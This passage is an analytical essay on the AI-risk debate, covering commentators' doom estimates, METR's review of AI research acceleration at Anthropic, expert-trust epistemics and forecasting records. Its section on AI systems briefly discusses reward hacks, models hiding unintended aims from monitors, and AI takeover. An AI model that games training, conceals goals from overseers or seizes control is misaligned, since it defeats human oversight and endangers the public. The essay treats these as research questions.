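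Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work after superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money, break into military networks, copy itself to other computers, and make itself so useful that shutting it down would cause chaos. Their view depends heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything, including planning and persuasion. An AI only slightly better than people, as Narayanan expects, might be much easier to stop.

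They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all, more promising. But people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, and AI models have often gained abilities that their developers did not predict. Companies would also have to hold back together, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. Irving is more hopeful about how many people would have to agree. He told Reed that fewer than ten people, mostly company chief executives and national leaders, could slow development if they chose to, but that none of the chief executives wants to hear it.

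## Which actors do the commentators say to watch?

Irving thinks chief executives and national leaders are the people who could slow AI down, but in his account of how everyone might die, the AI systems do the killing. Other commentators worry more about companies, governments, criminals and spies, or developers who give their models away. Someone who fears bioterrorists and someone who fears rogue AI can state the same p(doom), but they will look for different warning signs and want different laws.

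### The AI systems themselves

Kokotajlo fears losing control to AIs with unintended aims, and Christiano described a similar danger to Patel in November 2026. If nobody slows down, he sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

In Christiano's scenario, AI speeds up AI research, and at some point during the resulting intelligence explosion the companies lose control of what they are building. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre, without years of experience in the outside world, could leave people with very little chance of competing with it. For the next few generations of models, he expects help from better grading of their work and from fixes for "reward hacks", in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. But he gives no single current approach better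 than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the explosion.

His figures imply that he expects fast progress and is also pessimistic about control. Slowing down could only lower the chance of superintelligence within the year, so he must put the overall chance at one in three or less. He puts the risk of takeover in that year at about 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over, he must think a takeover would follow in at least 30% of the cases where one arrives (0.10 ÷ 0.33). This figure is rough, because he said only that 10% was closer to the truth than 1%.

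Christiano's story would be stronger if, in many different settings, a model pursued an aim nobody had given it and hid this from its monitors, especially if more capable models did so more often. Good behavior from next year's models would weaken his story only a little, since he expects existing methods to work on them. It would be more reassuring if a model that outperformed its supervisors still did what they meant when it had no reason to think anyone was checking.

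Narayanan pays more attention to the research process than to the systems' motives. Responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, he predicted that AI will take over any task people can specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people chances to intervene. A closed loop in which AI builds its own successor could remove those chances, and he thinks regulators should arguably target that loop rather than superintelligence or the amount of computing power. A company that closed the loop would worry both Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, and Kokotajlo, who expects one.

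### The leading companies

Coxon blamed his former employers. In his resignation post, which *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press. By his account, competition leaves too little time for safety, and the public doesn't learn how frightened insiders are.

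Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the fear but not about the companies' conduct. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. If a company gave up its lead to finish its safety work, that would count against Coxon's account but hardly affect Hubinger's, because a responsible company could still fail to solve alignment.

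Outside reviews can test how well a company judges its own risks. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff about their use of AI, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the company's next report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviews suggest that a company can be slow to notice how fast it is progressing, though they don't show that Anthropic was reckless. Christiano has the same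 worry about the whole industry.

### The American and Chinese governments

Smith argues in the September essay that both the sceptics and China need to be "properly scared" of AI. If Chinese leaders see advanced AI only as a prize, American companies will find it hard to justify slowing down, because their critics can point to a rival that hasn't.

Kokotajlo and Erdil told Patel that America should stop antagonising China. This is compatible with Smith's advice, because American threats may make Chinese leaders more afraid of America without making them more afraid of AI.

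Friendly statements after a summit are weak evidence that the danger from this rivalry is falling, because governments can make them without giving anything up. It would be much stronger evidence if each government accepted limits on training that the other could check, or if either held back a project of its own. A secret state programme to build superintelligence first would be a very bad sign.

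### People who steal or misuse models

A trained AI model is a large set of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Christiano's case for a pause depends on this. Suppose a company sees its models getting out of control during an intelligence explosion and wants to stop. If China has stolen the weights or the research secrets, it can continue from the same point, so the company would lose its lead without preventing disaster. Christiano therefore thinks companies should stop improving their training methods now and resume only when they can protect both the weights and the secrets.

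That condition may be hard to meet. Guards and encryption can protect a file of weights, but employees can remember research ideas and share them elsewhere. Also, if only the most careful companies pause, the others can catch up. Even so, Christiano's argument gives people who trust the companies' intentions a reason to worry, because a company with good intentions can still have its work stolen.

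A lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that a model's weights are secure, because a skilled thief may leave no trace and a company may prefer to keep quiet. It would be better evidence if independent experts tried to steal the weights and failed.

A criminal may need only an ordinary account to misuse AI, without stealing anything. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a "killer pathogen" that spreads too quickly and silently to stop. They fear that AI will help someone make one before governments and companies have perfected ways to detect and prevent it. Axios calls this plausible rather than likely.

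Axios and Coxon both describe what insiders say in private, but Axios heard about pathogens and Coxon heard that AI itself might kill everyone. The same person might think a pandemic is the most likely disaster and rogue AI the most deadly, and give either answer depending on how the question was worded. Axios doesn't name the leaders it heard from, so nobody can check their answers against what they say in public.

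Experiments can test part of the pathogen story by giving beginners laboratory tasks and comparing those who have an AI model with those who have only a search engine. If the AI made little difference, attacks by amateurs would seem less likely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the risk depends on whom the tools help most. The average American mass shooter has no special expertise or resources, so tools that help only trained biologists would add far fewer potential attackers than tools that help anyone.

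### Developers who release weights openly

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Transformer raises concerns about specialised biological design tools, most of which are open and have no guardrails. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects that people will soon take their biology questions to AI agents, which will use a range of these tools. A chatbot's safeguards may then matter less, because the dangerous step can happen in a tool that has none. The developer also can't recall the tool, because copies remain online.

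Companies try to prevent theft of their weights, which is a crime, but some developers choose to release theirs openly. A government could restrict open release by law, though that might concentrate power in fewer hands. Researchers can measure how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. A long lag gives defenders time to prepare for abilities that closed models have already shown. The case for restrictions would be weaker if open models became dangerously capable and serious attacks still didn't follow.

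### Smith's challenge to the usual focus

Smith thinks the debate dwells too much on an intelligence explosion, but summarises the evidence on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up, but that each further gain has required more research spending, and their model suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. Evidence from METR and Patel points the other way. But if AI will look godlike by 2040 in any case, as Smith believes, an intelligence explosion would affect when people have to live with such systems more than whether they do.

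An intelligence explosion matters most to people who fear the AI systems themselves. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough at biology, which ordinary progress could produce. In Doom Debates' *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith's main doom scenario is "Much Worse Than COVID-19".

He is right that ruling out an explosion would not make people safe, but speed still affects the other dangers. The pathogen story is a race between attackers and defenders, and if ten years of progress arrived in six months, the defenders would lose most of their time to prepare.

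The Doom Debates episode also discusses why incidents of rogue AI might lower p(doom), and how society responds after "growing pains". The same incident can make one person more worried and another less. It may show that AI systems have aims nobody intended, which supports Kokotajlo's view, but it may also prompt people to fix the problem before the systems become too powerful to stop.

### Who holds the evidence?

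Outsiders can't directly observe how much AI is speeding up AI research, because AI companies hold the best data. METR got an unusually close look inside one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

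METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

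METR also guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If overall progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would add about 0.8 times the old rate. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI would add only 0.24 times the old rate, and if it is 3 times as fast, 1.6 times. So even if the 80% is exactly right, AI's contribution could differ almost sevenfold across METR's stated range of uncertainty.

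Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so there is no good basis for assuming it is more alarming or more reassuring than the public evidence.

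In one case, outsiders do know how a public statement differed from a private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

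The factor of two mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

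The evidence about Google DeepMind comes from the company itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved even though AI was automating parts of the work. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

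These statements don't necessarily conflict. The situation may have changed in the weeks between them, or AI may have contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed. The setting may also have influenced the emphasis, since a safety report has to show that risks are under control, while an executive giving an interview has a product to promote. Without the underlying data, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

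### What can an outsider infer?

An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on tasks with clear answers, and that AI is part of the reason. METR's conclusion matches Anthropic's private estimate, but it isn't independent because METR relied on Anthropic's data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add evidence from models that the public can use. They also work at METR, and they warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

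The doubling may not extend to all of Anthropic's work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that summary omitted that METR had limited the finding to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

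The doubling also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra writes that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but a bottleneck might not appear until people have less of the work left to do.

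The companies' own figures mostly measure how much they use AI. According to Patel, the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of AI use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan objects that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. He notes that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but that the benefits to users remain unclear.

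A test outside the companies found a large gap between AI helping with research and doing it alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Even after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. This fits METR's result, because AI can make researchers much faster while people still supply the best ideas. But the test covered a single innovation, and the companies may have stronger unreleased models.

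An outside team that applied the same measure at several companies would help more than further reports from each company about itself. Evidence about the other dangers also tends to come from people with a stake in the answer:

| Actor | Indicator | Who reports it | Reporter's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Hidden, unintended aims in models that outperform their supervisors | AI companies; outside evaluators such as METR | Companies want to sell the models; evaluators need the companies to let them in |
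| Leading companies | Speed of progress, and whether they slow down after crossing their own thresholds | Anthropic and Google; METR | Fast progress attracts investors but also brings calls for restrictions |
| US and Chinese governments | Limits on training that each side can check | The two governments | Each would like the other to slow down first |
| Thieves and misusers | Attempts by hired experts to steal weights; trials of AI help for beginners | AI companies; security firms; researchers | Companies want to look secure; security firms sell protection |
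| Developers who release weights | How far open models lag behind closed ones | Anyone who downloads and tests them | Varies; companies with closed models gain from limits on open ones |

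## How can an outsider judge which commentators to trust on which question?

Most readers can't check METR's calculations or Patel's claims about AI research, so they have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes this as the problem of a novice and two experts, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice knows too little about the subject to settle the matter directly. Unlike a scientist testing a colleague, the novice has no answers of their own to compare with the experts' answers.

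Goldman, a philosopher, thought novices could use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that people on all sides of a dispute already use such evidence. He thinks it mostly helps them extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones, because judging the evidence well takes much of the expertise that novices lack.

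### What a novice can observe

Anyone can check some of the statements in an expert's argument, but only specialists can check others. For example, anyone can find out whether a computer chip takes three months to make, as Hotz says, but few people can judge whether a model that gets better at predicting text will also get better at planning experiments. Goldman suggests that novices can still watch how the debate goes. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered.

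This test works poorly on podcasts because, as Levy points out, a well-prepared speaker can sound convincing whether right or wrong. Yudkowsky has answered the same objections for many years, while an economist who debates him may be hearing his replies for the first time.

Opponents are more informative when they write down what they agree on. Kokotajlo, Narayanan, Kapoor and others did this in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by about 2028, but agreed that high scores would not mean AI could do the corresponding jobs. A novice can provisionally accept a point that both sides grant, without choosing between them.

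Agreement from other experts counts only if they might have noticed a mistake. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a second follower's agreement adds nothing to the first's. A safety researcher who looked hard for flaws in Yudkowsky's arguments and found none adds some support to them, but an outsider can't tell that researcher from one who would have agreed with anything he wrote. Levy points out that scientists rely on each other all the time, usually for good reasons, so it takes inside knowledge to tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

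Outsiders judge experts by their degrees, jobs and prizes. These credentials don't separate the leading commentators, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award and LeCun disagrees with the other two about AI danger. The award is good evidence that all three understand how neural networks learn, but neither it nor any other prize shows who is right about whether people could control a superintelligence.

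Goldman thought experts' track records might be a novice's best evidence. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only specialists can say today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. Novices can therefore check old predictions without becoming experts. They can check forecasts of AI test scores in this way, but not forecasts of extinction. Levy adds that in long-running disputes the two sides often disagree about what counts as a success. LeCun and Yudkowsky, for example, would probably disagree about whose views the Hugging Face break-in supports.

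### Interests on every side

As evidence that interests matter, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. The companies may have sponsored research on better drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to check who funded a study.

In the AI debate, it is often unclear which answer a person's interests favour. Company leaders can attract investment by saying that AI will soon be immensely powerful. Warning that it is dangerous may make them look responsible and advertise its power, but it may also bring on regulation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may have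 exaggerated, or they may have known about models that the panel had not seen.

Critics of the industry have interests too. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor have built audiences for their scepticism, so they stand to lose by changing their minds, as does Yudkowsky. Safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious, so staff could lose their jobs if it turned out to be negligible. Forecasters also have interests. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes claims about how soon AI will beat superforecasters, whose predictions the company sells.

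People tend to notice their opponents' interests before their own. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) likens AI developers to tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He is right that people whose careers depend on AI may find it hard to accept that it is dangerous, but a career that depends on the danger may make people just as reluctant to accept that it is small.

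A speaker's personal interest matters most when the speaker asks for trust. Suppose someone with nothing to gain would warn of disaster 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should raise that to about 31%. Suppose another speaker profits from alarm and would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. That warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the speaker would give the warning whether or not the danger were real, the estimate should stay at 10%. The speaker's interest is a reason to discount the warning, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

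When others can check an argument, it matters much less who makes it. If Hotz is right about how long a chip takes to make, owning a chip factory wouldn't make him wrong. A commentator's interest in the outcome is a good reason to check the premises carefully and look for evidence they left out, but it can't show that a premise is false.

Levy doubts that novices can tell which side's interests distort its judgment more, since scientists also compete for grants and prestige. This is a fair objection to using interests to decide which side to trust, but an outsider can still discount unsupported statements from both sides and spend more time on their arguments.

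### Which expertise fits which question?

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone an authority on every step of the argument.

| Question | Most relevant expertise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI reach a given level of ability? | Machine learning | How quickly people will put it to use |
| How fast will it spread through the economy and raise growth? | Economics | What future models will be able to do |
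| Can people steal models or use them in attacks? | Computer security, and biology for pathogens | Whether the models will have aims of their own |
| How will governments respond? | Political science | How much warning they will get |
| How sure should anyone be? | Forecasting | How AI systems work |

The question of whether people can control AI fits none of these rows well. Machine-learning researchers who specialise in safety come closest to having the relevant expertise, but none of them has supervised a system smarter than people. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" on safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher may know little about economics or diplomacy. Yampolskiy's own 99.9% estimate covers a century, so it depends on how governments and economies will behave as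 well as on how AI works.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, from the American research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way to live alongside it without losing meaningful control over human affairs, and enough stability between rival powers to build such an arrangement. Experts from other fields can help with the second, because a machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of how to keep relations between rival powers stable.

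Some researchers already ask people in several fields the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters. Readers can compare the economists' views with those of the AI experts.

A person's field may be a poor guide to their conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, and its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Matching expertise to questions is therefore more useful for judging someone's reasons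 than for predicting their answer.

### Speaking outside one's field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and found they did not work as he said. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who passes judgment in another field without the evidence or skills it requires.

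*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) suggests why experts misjudge problems outside their field. A new problem may look like ones they know but have different causes. They recognise the familiar features and apply reasoning that works in their own field, often with more confidence than a novice. For example, an economist might treat superintelligence as another wave of automation, and a programmer might treat a national economy as software that a clever enough engineer could rewrite.

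Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer and thinks each rarely works. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. The second is that evidence from one field settles the question, but then it is hard to explain why well-informed people still disagree. The third, and probably the most common, is that good thinking works in every field.

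Experiments suggest that skills transfer between similar tasks. In one, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when they shot at an underwater target at a new depth. But people also apply habits where they don't fit. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. Someone who understands today's language models may therefore be good at predicting what next year's will be like, but less good at predicting how the Chinese government would react to them.

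Kokotajlo's group now faces this problem. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research, Semafor reports. Someone can be good at predicting AI progress without knowing whether the two governments would agree to a pause or keep to it. Ballantyne would let the group investigate that question, and he also allows conditional claims. A claim such as "If both governments kept to a pause, safety researchers would have time to test their methods" stays close to what AI specialists know.

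#### Who decides where a field ends?

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Smith objects that fields usually decide for themselves who counts as an expert. He calls it squatting when a group whose members all praise each other occupies a subject without knowing much about it, which this arrangement can allow. He also argues that Ballantyne neglects what outsiders contribute. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci, for instance, argued for masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, against official guidance, and the experts later conceded that she was right.

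*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) says that computer scientists are not automatically safety experts, and suggests that an AI researcher who makes claims about safety should become more or less confident in them depending on how safety experts assess them. That is sensible for technical details, but if safety researchers also decided who was qualified to doubt that AI is dangerous, few doubters might qualify. AI companies would have a similar advantage if only people who had built large models could criticise the companies.

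Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that experts who comment outside their field ("trespassers") have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but that they also need to know when and to whom to defer. An outsider can look for signs that a commentator knows this, such as whether a computer scientist who predicts explosive economic growth discusses what economists have found about bottlenecks, or whether an economist who dismisses that prediction discusses what AI researchers have measured.

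Ballantyne calls a question *hybridized* if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. He suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and recommends that they do it together with experts from the other fields. A p(doom) covers so many fields that anyone who gives one is trespassing somewhere. A commentator's overall p(doom) therefore deserves less trust than the same person's forecast about a step they have studied.

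Levy applies the criticism to novices as well. To choose between two experts, a novice may have to make a judgment about a field in which even the experts can't agree. But novices don't always have to choose. They can give some weight to both answers.

### Who joins the field?

People who already worry about AI are more likely to go into safety research, and people who already believe in its potential are more likely to join the companies that build it. Each group's opinions therefore reflect both who joined and what they learned there.

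Suppose 200 of 1,000 equally well-informed students are worried about AI. If 10% of the worried students and 1% of the others become safety researchers, the recruits will include 20 worried people and 8 others. About 71% of the recruits will be worried, compared with 20% of all the students, even though nobody has learned anything new. The same arithmetic applies to a company if believers in fast progress are ten times as likely as doubters to join it.

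These figures are invented, and the real effect may be smaller. People may also become worried because of what they learn in the field, which is one way to read Field's survey. Researchers could find out how much each process matters by asking people for their views before they choose a career and again several years later.

AI companies also attract people who don't think AI is safe, as Hubinger's fears show. According to a copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir (2026), 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* by July 28, 2026, 267 of them anonymously. AI companies may attract people who expect AI to be powerful more than people who expect it to be safe. If so, agreement among their staff that progress will be fast is weaker evidence than it looks. But staff warnings about danger are harder to explain away as a result of companies recruiting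 optimists.

Consulting only people with no connection to AI doesn't solve the problem, since they may know too little. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that on the arrival of AGI there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". It therefore helps to compare groups that people join for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel gave nearly the same forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. Superforecasters qualify by forecasting accurately on other subjects, so selection into AI careers can't easily explain their forecasts, although the experts may have influenced them.

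### Scoring Kokotajlo and Narayanan

Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about how soon AI will fully automate AI research and how fast the economy will change once AI is that capable. The table scores each man on both questions, using Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Each kind is worth up to two points, except past record, which is worth up to four because Goldman thought it might be the best evidence. A higher score for interests means less reason for suspicion. The scores are rough judgments, and other readers could reasonably score some items differently.

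| Evidence (maximum) | Automating AI research: Kokotajlo | Automating AI research: Narayanan | Economic change: Kokotajlo | Economic change: Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement (2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third-party appraisal (2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Interests (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past record (4) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (12) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

On automating AI research, Kokotajlo gets full marks for his arguments because his group publishes a model whose assumptions anyone can inspect and change. Narayanan makes a good point that some work is hard to specify, but it doesn't provide a date. Narayanan scores higher on agreement because the panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050, though Christiano, like Kokotajlo, expects very fast progress. Narayanan leads a university team that evaluates AI agents, and Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Both have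 built public reputations on their positions.

Kokotajlo's record of predicting AI's abilities puts him ahead of Narayanan. Williams says that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. His group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. It counts against him that this forecast was too fast and that his own group scored it. Narayanan has made fewer dated predictions about AI's abilities that outsiders can already check.

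On economic change, the ranking reverses, because Narayanan's four stages give a reason to expect slow change, while Kokotajlo relies more on analogies. The panel doesn't clearly support either man. Its experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to electricity's, and the same chance that it will be greater. Neither man is an economist, but Narayanan's work on AI agents has some bearing on how fast companies will adopt them. It is too early to check their main predictions about the economy, so neither gets credit for his track record.

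Kokotajlo's lead on automating AI research depends on the extra weight given to past record. If that row were worth only two points, like the others, his score on it would fall to 1.5 and Narayanan's to 0.5, and they would tie at 6.5 overall. Narayanan's lead on the economy doesn't depend on any single row, but he scores only 5 out of 12, so an outsider should also consult economists who have studied how earlier technologies spread.

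## What do the commentators' forecasting records show?

Kokotajlo's past predictions ranked him above Narayanan on the question of automating AI research, but his own group had graded some of them. A forecasting record deserves that much weight only if someone has scored it fairly.

### How to score a record

A scorer needs a dated claim about a clear event, such as "An AI will reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025." "AI will transform mathematics" is too vague to score because people could keep disagreeing about whether it has happened. The claim also needs a probability, since someone who called the event 55% likely shouldn't get the same score as someone who called it 99% likely. The scorer must also fix a rule for choosing claims before seeing how they turned out. Otherwise they could favour hits or misses depending on their opinion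 of the commentator.

The standard mark for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average score over many questions. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A person who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average of 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), but 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

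Some questions are much easier than others, so comparing two people's Brier scores is fair only if they answered the same ones. Many forecasts about AI are single numbers, such as a test score, with no probability attached. For those, a scorer can only compare the number with the result or, if the forecaster gave a range, check whether the result fell inside it.

Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition grades every one in its original wording, which is a good rule for choosing claims. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. These totals don't show how bold the predictions were, and a team could get a much higher hit rate by predicting every year that nothing unusual will happen. The report's team also grades its own predictions,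 and it advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

### Forecasts of what AI can do were mostly too slow

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months. He concluded that nearly everyone, including him, had underestimated AI progress.

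The most useful part of his review comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. The institute wrote the questions, so he couldn't choose ones that suited him.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
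| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they came close to that score more than three years early. Even so, he expected faster progress than most of the panel. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the two that didn't were much too slow. Only his revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

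Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost at once. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. (Todd's figure of 53% probably refers to a different set of problems, since the benchmark changes over time.) A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, with none solving more than one. The improvement was therefore real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

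In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The survey used a starting point of 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the year-end forecast.

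The five misses in Todd's table are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because a single mistake, underestimating how fast models improve, would produce all of them. A better model tends to do better at maths, programming and long tasks, and then it earns more money.

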